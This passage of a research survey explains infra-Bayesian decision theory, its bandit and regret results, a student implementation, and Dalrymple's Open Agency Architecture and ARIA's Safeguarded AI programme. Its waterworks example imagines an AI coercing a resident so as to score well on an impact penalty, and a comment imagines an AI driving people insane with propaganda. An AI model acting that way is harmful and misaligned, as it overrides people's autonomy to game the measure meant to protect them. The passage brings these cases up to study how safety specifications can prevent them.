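Suppose one hypothesis correctly predicts that the even bits are always 0, and treats the odd bits as fair coin flips because it has to assign them some probability. A rival hypothesis gives every bit a 90% chance of being 0. In fact the odd bits are all 0 too. The first hypothesis gives each observed pair of bits a probability of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the rival gives it 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After ten pairs, the evidence favours the rival by about 124 to 1. The agent now expects one even bit in ten to be 1, although it started with a hypothesis that was exactly right about the even bits.

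An infra-Bayesian hypothesis avoids this by leaving the odd bits unspecified. Filan asked why one shouldn't average over all the distributions that such a hypothesis allows. Kosoy answered that any average is itself a single distribution, so the original problem returns. If the agent instead keeps the whole set, and the true environment is in it, the agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value it calculated.

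Kosoy argues that the problem is unavoidable when the environment contains something that predicts the agent. A predictor that simulates the agent is too complex for the agent to simulate in return, so the agent can't have an exact hypothesis about it.

### Two candidate coins

Suppose somebody is about to flip a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and an agent has no idea how the coin was chosen. A bet pays 1 if the coin lands heads. A Bayesian who considers both biases equally likely values the bet at 0.5. An agent that values bets by their worst case values it at 0.25, and values the same bet on tails at 0.25 as well.

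People often behave like the second agent. Kosoy gives the example of the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. Most people will pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because a bet paying $100 on red and one paying $100 on black would together be worth $100, so they couldn't both be worth less than $50. If the chance of red could be anything from 40% to 60%, each bet is worth $40 under the worst-case rule.

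The rule also makes random choice useful. An agent that flips its own fair coin to decide whether to bet on heads or tails wins half the time with either candidate coin, so its worst case rises from 0.25 to 0.5. A Bayesian never gains from randomising this way.

So far the agent's beliefs are an ordinary set of probability distributions, which the literature on imprecise probability calls a credal set. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in a mathematics wiki, infradistributions generalise credal sets just as credal sets generalise probability distributions. Each member of an infradistribution $\Psi$ has a distribution $\mu$, a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The value of a reward function $f$ is its value under the worst member:

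$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{(\lambda\mu,\,b)\in\Psi} \big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b\big)$$

The weights and offsets matter once the agent learns something. Suppose the coin will be flipped twice. If the first flip lands tails, the game ends and the agent gets 1. If it lands heads, the agent can either take 0.5 or bet on the second flip, which pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails. Before the first flip, the two plans have these expected rewards:

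| Plan if the first flip lands heads | 75% coin | 25% coin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the second flip | 0.8125 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| Take 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The agent should plan to bet. Suppose the first flip then lands heads. If the agent ignores tails and considers only the second flip, the bet is worth 0.25 in the worst case, which is less than 0.5. It would abandon its plan, even though the plan already allowed for heads.

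Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this. When an observation $L$ rules out part of what could have happened, the reward the agent would have received there moves into the offset:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu\mathbf{1}_L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-\mathbf{1}_L)\,g]\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_L$ is 1 where the observation holds and 0 elsewhere, and $g$ is the reward. After heads, the 75% coin has weight 0.75 and offset 0.25, and the 25% coin has weight 0.25 and offset 0.75. The agent then rescales the weights and offsets so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. This gives the 75% coin weight 1 and no offset, and the 25% coin weight 1/3 and offset 2/3. The bet is now worth 0.75 with either coin, and taking 0.5 is worth 0.5 in the worst case, so the agent bets as planned. The agent has less need to protect itself against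 the 25% coin, because with that coin it would probably have won already by getting tails.

An infra-Bayesian's beliefs after the first flip depend on what tails would have paid, unlike a Bayesian's. This update rule is one of the most distinctive parts of the theory, but Kosoy acknowledged on AXRP that two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler, had already considered an equivalent one. The economists described it in terms of orderings of policies, and Kosoy and Appel restated it with sets of weighted distributions and offsets.

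### From incomplete models to physicalism

The 2020 sequence also grew out of earlier work within the program. Its opening post, signed Diffractor and Vanessa, traces the project to Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models, which Appel had decided to look into. The two then worked together for five months. Kosoy's list of contributions includes the new form of the update rule, the connection to reinforcement learning, and the analysis of problems with predictors. In those problems, the agents behave more or less as functional decision theory recommends. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including inside a predictor.

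Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in late 2021, addresses a problem that researchers at MIRI named naturalized induction. In the usual mathematics of AI, a hypothesis predicts what the agent will observe. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, so predicting observations from them also requires "bridge rules" that translate these into the readings of a particular camera. Because these rules are very complicated, even a theory that physicists consider simple becomes a complicated hypothesis for the agent.

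Kosoy illustrates the problem with a towel thrown over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI might then consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. A physicist would find this absurd, because nothing in physics singles out one camera. But "all pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of the AI's own observations, so an agent that prefers short hypotheses has little reason to reject this one.

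In physicalism, a hypothesis describes the universe from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that universe where the code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism depends on the 2020 sequence. Kosoy says it starts from infra-Bayesianism combined with "Turing reinforcement learning", in which the agent also has a computer to experiment with and can be uncertain about what a program will output. The agent needs to represent that uncertainty to reason about where its own code is running. Kosoy later used physicalism in PreDCA, a proposal for aligning AI. Under this proposal, an AI would detect which agents exist by checking whether the physical world would be different if a given program had a different output,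 and then work out what those agents want.

### Bandits with sets of probabilities

The proofs in the 2024 thesis on imprecise bandits don't need the earlier infra-Bayesian work, so by the deletion test the thesis doesn't depend on the 2020 sequence. Kosoy builds the proofs on ordinary credal sets, without offsets, and cites textbooks on imprecise probability and papers on bandits but no forum posts. Still, a forum comment by Kosoy reports results of the same form for a similar class of bandits, so the thesis very probably grew out of the forum work.

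One of its examples is a city that has to set its traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach and another to the cinema. The average number of leisure trips is constant but unknown, and how they divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. The city can learn this average but not the split, because the split may follow no stable pattern, and a small change to the lights might send everybody the other way. Each setting of the lights therefore has a set of possible traffic distributions.

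The thesis measures performance by regret, which after $N$ rounds is $N \cdot V$ minus the total reward the agent can expect under the worst behaviour the sets allow. Here $V$ is the best reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. This is a modest standard, because it compares the agent's reward with what the agent could have guaranteed rather than with what would have worked best in hindsight.

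The algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses that fit the evidence. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, then repeats that hypothesis's best action until it has enough data to discard a sizeable part of the collection. Kosoy proves that regret, the total shortfall in reward, grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. If the hypotheses are clearly enough separated, regret grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

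Kosoy ended the thesis with a list of open problems. The thesis's bound on regret grew with the square of the hypothesis space's number of dimensions, although earlier researchers had achieved linear growth for ordinary linear bandits. The thesis also didn't cover environments with a state that lasts from one decision to the next, or how much computation the algorithm needs.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) made progress on the first two. For the bandits in the thesis, Appel and Kosoy improved the bound from

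$$\tilde{O}\Big(Z^2\big(\tfrac{1}{S}+1\big)R\sqrt{WN}\Big) \quad\text{to}\quad \tilde{O}\Big(Z\big(\tfrac{1}{S}+1\big)R\sqrt{WN}\Big)$$

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. $Z$ is the dimension of the hypothesis space and $W$ is the number of equations that define each credal set. $S$ and $R$ are geometric quantities that Kosoy introduced in the thesis, where she also showed that bounds of this type can't do without them. With ten dimensions, the first factor falls from 100 to 10. This result extends the thesis and depends on its definitions.

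Appel and Kosoy also covered environments whose state changes during an episode. Yi Tian and colleagues had studied a version of this problem as a game against an unpredictable opponent, and proved that regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes. Appel and Kosoy reduced this bound to $\sqrt{T}$. For a million episodes, that factor falls from 10,000 to 1,000, though other factors in the bound also change. Kosoy had pointed out in the thesis that one could read Tian and colleagues' result as a theorem about credal sets, so researchers outside the program had proved an infra-Bayesian result without intending to.

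Appel and Kosoy's new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so the last of the three problems remained open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* took it up in 2026. This is the clearest case in any of the five programs of later papers solving some of the problems that an earlier one listed as open.

Even here, much of the mathematics comes from outside. The 2025 paper's general framework extends Dylan Foster and colleagues' "decision-estimation coefficient", which measures how much reward an agent may have to give up while it still can't tell its hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy had to change what it means for the agent's beliefs to be close to a hypothesis, and their measure of distance works in only one direction. A prediction of a 50% chance of heads agrees with a hypothesis that allows anything from 40% to 60%, but a prediction of "anything from 40% to 60%" doesn't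 agree with a hypothesis of exactly 50%.

### Predicting a set of answers

In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Kosoy removes probabilities altogether. A learner sees a situation $x$ and predicts a set of possible answers $\alpha$. The true hypothesis $h^*$ also gives a set of answers, and the actual answer $y$ is one of them. The prediction is correct if

$$y \in \alpha \subseteq h^*(x)$$

The learner's prediction must include the actual answer and nothing that the true rule forbids. For example, somebody who knows Python can predict that a file starting with "2=" must continue with another "=". After "2==", the next character could be "3" or "x" but not "#". Predicting the probability of each possible character would be much harder, and those probabilities might keep changing.

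In the classical theory, where each situation has one correct answer, a learner either makes a limited number of mistakes or can be forced to keep making them at a steady rate. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning has a third case, in which mistakes grow roughly as the square root of the number of predictions. The same three cases occur in "apple tasting", an established problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Kosoy translates apple tasting into ambiguous learning without changing the number of mistakes, which explains why the cases match.

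The paper cites the research on bandits with sets of probability distributions as using a more general kind of multivalued hypothesis, and says it uses plain sets of answers for simplicity. Its definitions and upper bounds come from a different tradition, the theory of how many mistakes a learner must make. So it shares an idea with the program's earlier work but doesn't depend on any of its theorems.

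### An agent that runs

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) continues the line of work from the forum. A student team in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, wrote the paper, which describes what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems.

An infradistribution generally has infinitely many members, but by a result from one of Appel's 2020 posts, only the "minimal" ones affect any decision. The team therefore stored only the corners of the minimal set, as one might store a cube by listing its eight corners. The update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. The program can combine hypotheses by averaging them with weights, as a Bayesian would, or by leaving them unweighted and judging each choice by the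 hypothesis that gives the worst result. The second method represents Knightian uncertainty, in which there is no basis for assigning probabilities.

This work takes its central objects, update rule and method of storage from the 2020 sequence. It cites neither Kosoy's thesis nor the 2025 papers, although its first test of Knightian uncertainty is a bandit problem in which each arm has a set of possible probabilities.

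In that test, one arm pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in every round, perhaps in whatever way is worst for the agent, so past results don't reliably predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than the first arm would have given, when the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the first arm can fall short by 0.5.

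The team compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme case, so some of them chose the first arm. The test shows that the program works as intended, but a sensible Bayesian who spread their belief evenly over the allowed range would also choose the second arm, as the team acknowledges.

Another test used a small version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, an agent that always takes only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ dollars on average, and one that always takes both earns $11 - 10\alpha$. With a 90% accurate predictor, these averages are $9 and $2. They are equal at $\alpha = 0.55$. The team's agent took one box above this threshold and both below it, which is the best policy in each case.

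The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and let the contents of the box depend on the policy. Any agent that did the same with ordinary probabilities would get the same result. The test therefore supports comparing policies this way but provides little evidence about infradistributions.

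The most informative experiment has a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether the world is risky. The reported regrets imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of disaster on each pull of the trapped arm, from which one can work out what each agent did in a typical run:

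| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | Pulls the trapped arm once |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | Pulls the trapped arm once |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | Pulls the trapped arm about 64 times |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | Pulls the worse arm 99 times |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | Pulls the worse arm once |

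The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with a correct prior. But when nearly every world is safe, it still avoids whichever arm seems to give the higher reward, because any trap would be on that arm. Its regret is then about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The value of this caution depends on how bad a disaster would be and how much one trusts the prior.

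The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses, a finite number of outcomes and problems without a lasting state. Regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. The update rule mainly serves to keep an agent faithful to a plan over several steps, which these problems hardly test. The team lists multi-step decisions as future work.

### What the program shares with its neighbours

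The papers' strongest outside link is to work that predates all five programs. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 algorithm makes predictions by running an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market whenever the odds conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds stayed inaccurate, the bettor for a true hypothesis would keep profiting and eventually own more than all the money in the market, which is impossible.

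This isn't enough by itself. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an arm's reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is too optimistic, but it is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* credits three works with inspiring the market: a 2017 conference paper on logical induction by Garrabrant, Critch and three others; a paper on forecasting by Glenn Shafer, Vladimir Vovk and Akimichi Takemura; and Kosoy's 2017 paper on incomplete models. Garrabrant and Critch therefore influenced infra-Bayesianism through joint work that came before they founded their own programs. Appel and Kosoy devised the proofs for the market themselves.

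Kosoy and Demski discussed logical induction at length in a forum thread. Demski thought that it and infra-Bayesianism generalise ordinary probability in two independent directions, and that a broader theory might contain both, perhaps a market with separate prices for buying and selling. Kosoy agreed with the aim but preferred to reach it through Turing reinforcement learning. She also questioned the standard that no trader can exploit a logical inductor, because she saw no reason to care about trades that nobody in the agent's environment could make. She said that a theory with all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of possible goals would convince her. The 2025 market quotes one price, not two, so it isn't the combination Demski suggested.

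Searches of Kosoy's and Appel's posts and comments found no definition or proof that infra-Bayesianism takes from Cartesian frames, natural abstractions or boundaries, though they could have missed remarks deep in a thread. Appel's *Countably Factored Spaces* contributes to Garrabrant's program but uses no infradistributions. The subjects do overlap. Kosoy and Garrabrant both call the usual division between agent and environment "Cartesian", but Kosoy wants hypotheses without it, while Garrabrant wanted to be able to draw it in different places. Critch looks for agents by measuring what leaks across a boundary, and PreDCA would identify them by what depends on a program's output. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods mathematically.

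### Natural latents measured by program length

Infra-Bayesianism's most direct link to natural abstractions concerns a version of natural latents that doesn't use probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell replaced entropy with program length, as in the version of condensation for particular strings. Two strings are independent given a third if the shortest program that produces both from the third is about as long as the shortest programs that produce each from it, combined. The third string is redundant if a very short program can recover it from either of the others.

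A forum comment praises this result and proposes a way to construct examples, which the original post lacked. The comment is probably Kosoy's, but its text doesn't identify its author. The commenter says the result makes natural latents look more like a useful concept for the theory of agents and less like a by-product of drawing Bayes nets.

The proposed construction takes a long program $\Lambda$ that always halts and runs it on long random strings $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ to produce the observations:

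$$x_i = T(\Lambda, \phi_i)$$

Here $T$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The commenter guesses that $\Lambda$ is then, with high probability, a natural latent for the observations, but adds a question mark to the claim.

The question mark is justified. Suppose $\Lambda$ contains a secret key of 1,000 random bits and encrypts the first 1,000 bits of each random string by flipping every bit where the key has a one. The encrypted strings are still random, so the observations reveal nothing about the key. $\Lambda$ makes the observations independent, but one can't recover $\Lambda$ from them. The construction works for some programs, such as one that prints the key and then copies the random string, but it needs a further condition to ensure that the observations reveal the program.

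The work on natural latents and condensation described earlier doesn't use the construction, and the searches found no later post that does. The commenter also doubted that the larger theory could define useful categories from the structure of the data alone, because which categories are useful depends partly on what an agent wants. The commenter suggests that rate-distortion theory, which studies how to compress data when some errors matter more than others, might partly fix this. The comment doesn't use infra-Bayesianism, so even if Kosoy wrote it, it links the two researchers' interests more than their theories.

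### Why few outsiders use it

The program's difficulty is one likely reason it has few outside links. Filan told Kosoy on AXRP that many people were putting off reading the posts because they looked mathematical and the benefit was unclear. Diffractor and Kosoy later added a note to the opening post advising newcomers not to start there, because the notation is obsolete. They recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, but add that the old sequence has some results that aren't available anywhere else, so anyone who wants to build on those results still has to learn the old notation.

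People who do know the theory also disagree about what it is for. In another forum thread, a commenter argued that a version able to compete with language models would probably be a change in how developers train them, making the models more cautious when uncertain. That version would keep the theory's general attitude but few of its theorems. The commenter thought this had already happened in the work of Michael Cohen, another researcher who studies pessimistic agents, and recalled him mentioning infra-Bayesianism about once, as a source of intuition.

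Kosoy replied that she doesn't see safer language-model agents as a promising route to aligned AI, and that researchers need a theory of agents before they can judge which routes are promising. She compared the goal to information theory, which engineers can rely on when they design communication systems. She declined to discuss practical approximations of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought publishing them could be dangerous. Some uses of the theory may therefore be deliberately unpublished.

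## The Open Agency Architecture: one proposal drawing on several programs

Kosoy would not discuss practical uses of infra-Bayesianism in public, but David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, proposed one in December 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* also draws on the theory of boundaries, though Dalrymple was an outsider to both theories. He later led Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme that tried to develop the idea.

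### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple wanted an AI system that could end the period in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. The Open Agency Architecture splits the work among many systems. Some AI systems help scientists write an explicit mathematical model of the world, and others help people state what they want. Another system searches for a plan that does well in the model, and a checker tries to prove that the plan is safe in the model. People review the plan before anyone carries it out. The plan has a time limit, so they can change course later.

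A proof of this kind would rule out dangerous behaviour whatever its cause, but only if the model is accurate and the list of things the AI must not do is adequate. Dalrymple drew on infra-Bayesian ideas for the model and on boundaries for the list. Natural abstractions had a smaller role. He hoped they would keep the formal descriptions short enough for people to check, but the post uses no theorem about them.

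### Models that admit ignorance

Any model of the world will leave much uncertain, so Dalrymple's model would contain a set of probability distributions, and a proof would have to hold for all of them. Suppose a plan for an electricity grid causes a blackout only if two power lines fail on the same day, and each has a 1% to 3% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of a blackout that day is at most 0.09%. But if the model doesn't specify how the failures are related, the chance could be as high as 3%, because one storm might bring down both lines.

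In a footnote, Dalrymple says he mostly uses "infra-Bayesian" to mean credal sets, which several groups had discovered under other names before Kosoy and Appel. So by the deletion test, the plan depends on credal sets but not on infra-Bayesianism. He also set aside infra-Bayesian physicalism because he thought policies based on it would not meet conservative safety requirements. For a temporary system, he preferred to specify by hand the division between agent and world, along with the bridge rules that physicalism was designed to avoid.

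Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, uses ignorance for a second purpose. The AI would lose points for changing the world from what would have happened without it. That rule could backfire, since one way to keep people on their predicted path is to control them. Suppose an AI that runs a waterworks predicts that a resident will walk to the park on 99% of days. If the AI leaves the resident alone, side effects of its work change the resident's plans on 3% of days. If it forces the resident to walk every day, the result differs from what would have happened on only 1% of days, so the AI loses fewer points by using force.

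If the model instead allows any probability that the resident would have walked, then in the worst case the resident would never have gone, and coercion is wrong every day. Leaving the resident alone still changes only 3% of days, so it is now the better policy. This argument needs only a credal set, without the offsets that distinguish infradistributions. A commenter asked how Dalrymple would measure the difference from what would have happened, since almost anything a powerful AI does will unpredictably affect people's later lives. The list doesn't define this difference.

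A comment on the 2022 post identifies the main technical difficulty as making the set of distributions wide enough that every dangerous plan fails under at least one of them, but narrow enough that some useful plan passes under all of them. The commenter thought there should be a toy example of this, and reported that Dalrymple agreed.

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) explained the plan to a wider audience, with comments from Kosoy and proofreading by Dalrymple. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and suggested starting with a toy version of the video game Super Mario. They also reported Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence. This is a serious obstacle because the project needs experts from many fields to check the model.

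In a later review of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one of its authors regretted that the toy game still didn't exist after two years, and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending plans of this kind to policymakers. The SPAR team's infra-Bayesian agent of May 2026 can't serve as the missing prototype, because it can't handle problems with a lasting state, which even a simple video game has.

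### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

In the 2022 post, Dalrymple stated the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that people can find a list of measurable features of possible futures such that humanity very probably survives if all the features stay near zero, and some feasible plan can keep them there. In January 2024, *Safety First* presented the hypothesis as a claim that preventing disaster is a separate goal from giving people everything they want. Dalrymple endorsed *Safety First* in a comment.

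Kolly and Segerie report his example of protecting an audience's hearing at a concert. Someone who knows nothing about music can still do this by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. The feature to keep at zero is the number of decibels above 80. This is feasible because the band can turn its amplifiers down, but it doesn't make the concert good.

Dalrymple wanted most of the list to protect humanity by prohibiting violations of people's Markov blankets. This would cover violence and pandemics, in which a weapon or virus enters the body from outside, but probably not cancer, which grows inside the blanket.

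*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (May 2023) collects Dalrymple's statements on the subject. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version that is good enough to use. In one statement from 2022, he describes a "night watchman", an AI that guarantees everyone basic security and does nothing more. He would score it by the citizen who fares worst, counting boundary violations and lack of basic natural resources. Suppose one plan does 9 units of harm to one person and none to 99 others, while another does 1 unit to each of the 100. The night watchman would choose the second, although it does more harm in total. This is the worst-case rule of infra-Bayesianism, applied to people instead of probability distributions.

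One commenter on *Safety First* objected to the hypothesis, arguing that anybody who can stop an AI from killing everyone can also tell it to avoid whatever a language model predicts people would dislike. This would weaken the case for restricting the first systems to bare safety, though the commenter accepted that such a check might not withstand much pressure from a powerful AI.

The other objection, in a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*, was that an AI might drive people insane with propaganda, and that defining this harm might require a full account of human values. Critch's definition of a boundary doesn't help define this harm, because lies that reach a person through the eyes and ears come through the passive boundary and so cause no infiltration. Dalrymple answered with the other half of the proposal. If the model contains almost no information about how people behave,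 the search for a plan will steer away from propaganda. He acknowledged that somebody could deliberately put a detailed model of human responses back in, but treated that as a problem of misuse.

### Three uses for boundaries

In the conversation published in February 2024, Lakin asked whether Dalrymple, Critch and Garrabrant wanted different things from boundaries. Lakin understood Garrabrant to be interested in how boundaries keep causes local and the world predictable, which is a different question from how to protect agents. Critch seemed to hope that an AI could cooperate safely with anyone by finding and following the right boundary protocol. Dalrymple thought these summaries were roughly right, but they are second-hand, and Lakin had not yet spoken to Critch.

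Dalrymple himself wanted to formalise rules against harming people and overriding their autonomy, and perhaps against excluding them from cooperation. He thought boundaries might also be useful in modelling, such as when dividing a fluid into cells and tracking the flow across their borders. But he was content for people to identify the important boundaries after building the model.

These aims need different mathematics. Dalrymple's 2022 hypothesis calls for features of a single possible future, so that a checker can tell whether that future contains a violation. Critch's infiltration is a property of a whole probability distribution. In the earlier example of the noisy neighbours, infiltration is 0.31 bits a night, averaged over everything that might happen, while on any particular night the noise either wakes the family or doesn't.

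Infiltration is also calculated from a single probability distribution, but Dalrymple's model contains many. If the neighbours might hold parties on 10% to 50% of evenings, infiltration could range from 0.19 to 0.32 bits a night. A checker could use the largest value, but Dalrymple's 2022 post doesn't say how to combine the two theories.

### What the programme documents define

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed that it fund a "gatekeeper". This system would let an AI operate only with a proof that the probability of harm stays below a limit in every condition the model allows. The sample specification, in slightly simpler notation, is

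$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\,\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_v(\text{AI},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\text{Harmed}_v(\text{nothing},\omega)\,\big] < 10^{-4}$$

Here $\omega$ stands for circumstances outside the AI's control and $v$ for a person. The expression inside the brackets is 1 if the AI harms somebody who would have been safe if it had done nothing, and 0 otherwise. If a grid controller prevents a hundred injuries in a blackout but electrocutes one engineer who would otherwise have been safe, the expression is still 1. The total probability of such cases must be below one in 10,000.

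Dalrymple's thesis doesn't define "Harmed". Somebody could define it as a boundary violation, but the thesis contains no formal specification of agent boundaries. None of its 58 references is to Critch or Garrabrant, and it doesn't credit their work even as inspiration.

Infra-Bayesianism appears in a footnote and an appendix of the thesis. Dalrymple wanted to combine probability with Knightian uncertainty, and the footnote lists three existing constructions for doing so. One comes from Matteo Mio and two colleagues, who work on the logic of computer programs. Another is Kosoy and Appel's "homogeneous ultracontributions", from their paper on physicalism. The third is a convex set of probability distributions.

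In the first two, the probabilities in a member of the set may add up to less than one, which allows for a process that sometimes never finishes. Each member is like a member of an infradistribution, but without an offset. The set also contains every smaller version of each member, but these can't raise the largest probability of harm, so they don't affect a safety limit.

Dalrymple says that Kosoy and Appel independently found much the same structure as Mio and colleagues, and asks whether the two can be unified. The citation refers to a precisely defined mathematical object, but the thesis neither reproduces the definition nor proves anything with it, and it offers two alternatives. The citation is a courtesy citation under the deletion test, though Dalrymple's interest in the subject may owe more to Kosoy and Appel than that label suggests.

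Participants at a December 2023 workshop raised the difficulty that the order of steps matters in these constructions. Suppose somebody flips a fair coin and an opponent names a side. If the opponent must choose before the flip, the guess matches the coin half the time. If the opponent sees the result first, they can make the guess match every time or never. Two ordinary random draws would give the same probabilities in either order, and programming languages for probability are much easier to use when this holds.

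ARIA's call for proposals on the mathematics, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. It uses "boundaries" in an engineering sense, not a protective one, for the interfaces where values in connected systems must match, such as the flow through a pipe between two water tanks.

The thesis relies more on category theory. Dalrymple wanted to build large models by connecting smaller ones, and cited Myers for a general framework for doing so. The account of the April 2024 boundaries workshop also recommended Myers's theory as a common language. ARIA and people working on boundaries therefore shared a mathematical tool that each could have found without the other.

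### ARIA's funding of infra-Bayesian research

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* and *Ambiguous Online Learning* both acknowledge funding from ARIA. The funding may have made the papers possible, but it doesn't show that ARIA's programme uses their results or that the papers use anything from the programme. Both papers build on established learning theory. The 2024 thesis appeared before them, so it couldn't have used them.

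ARIA had its own reasons to support research on sets of probabilities, and could fund it without adopting infra-Bayesianism as a theory of agents. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists imprecise probability and category theory among the expertise of the teams ARIA chose to develop the programme's modelling language.

### The programme after 2025

ARIA had planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant to train AI systems to build the models and find the proofs. Applications were due by 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said the agency had stopped the competition because AI had advanced faster than he expected, and he thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. He had also come to think the competition would probably end with no winner.

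ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann's new version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) begins with cybersecurity, where AI agents would write software along with proofs that it is correct. Ammann also thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and wanted to make society more resilient instead. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple gave up on a general slowdown after China set out to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment, and now favours a coalition of aligned AI systems that can prove things to each other.

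The 2026 thesis keeps the requirement that models handle Knightian uncertainty and aims to extend verification to imprecise probabilities. But it no longer names a specific construction, and its reading list of 17 works includes nothing by Kosoy or Appel. It also keeps the limit on harm compared with doing nothing, and still doesn't define harm. Critch and Garrabrant are still missing, but Myers appears as coauthor of a 2026 paper on combining proofs that connected systems are stable.

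The new applications also make a general definition of harm less urgent. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a firewall with a proof of correctness, which would protect connections between parts of the power grid and other infrastructure. Its designers have to specify which messages may pass, and that is probably much easier than defining a violation of a person's boundary. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so the teams ARIA funds could still use infra-Bayesian definitions or agent boundaries in their own papers.
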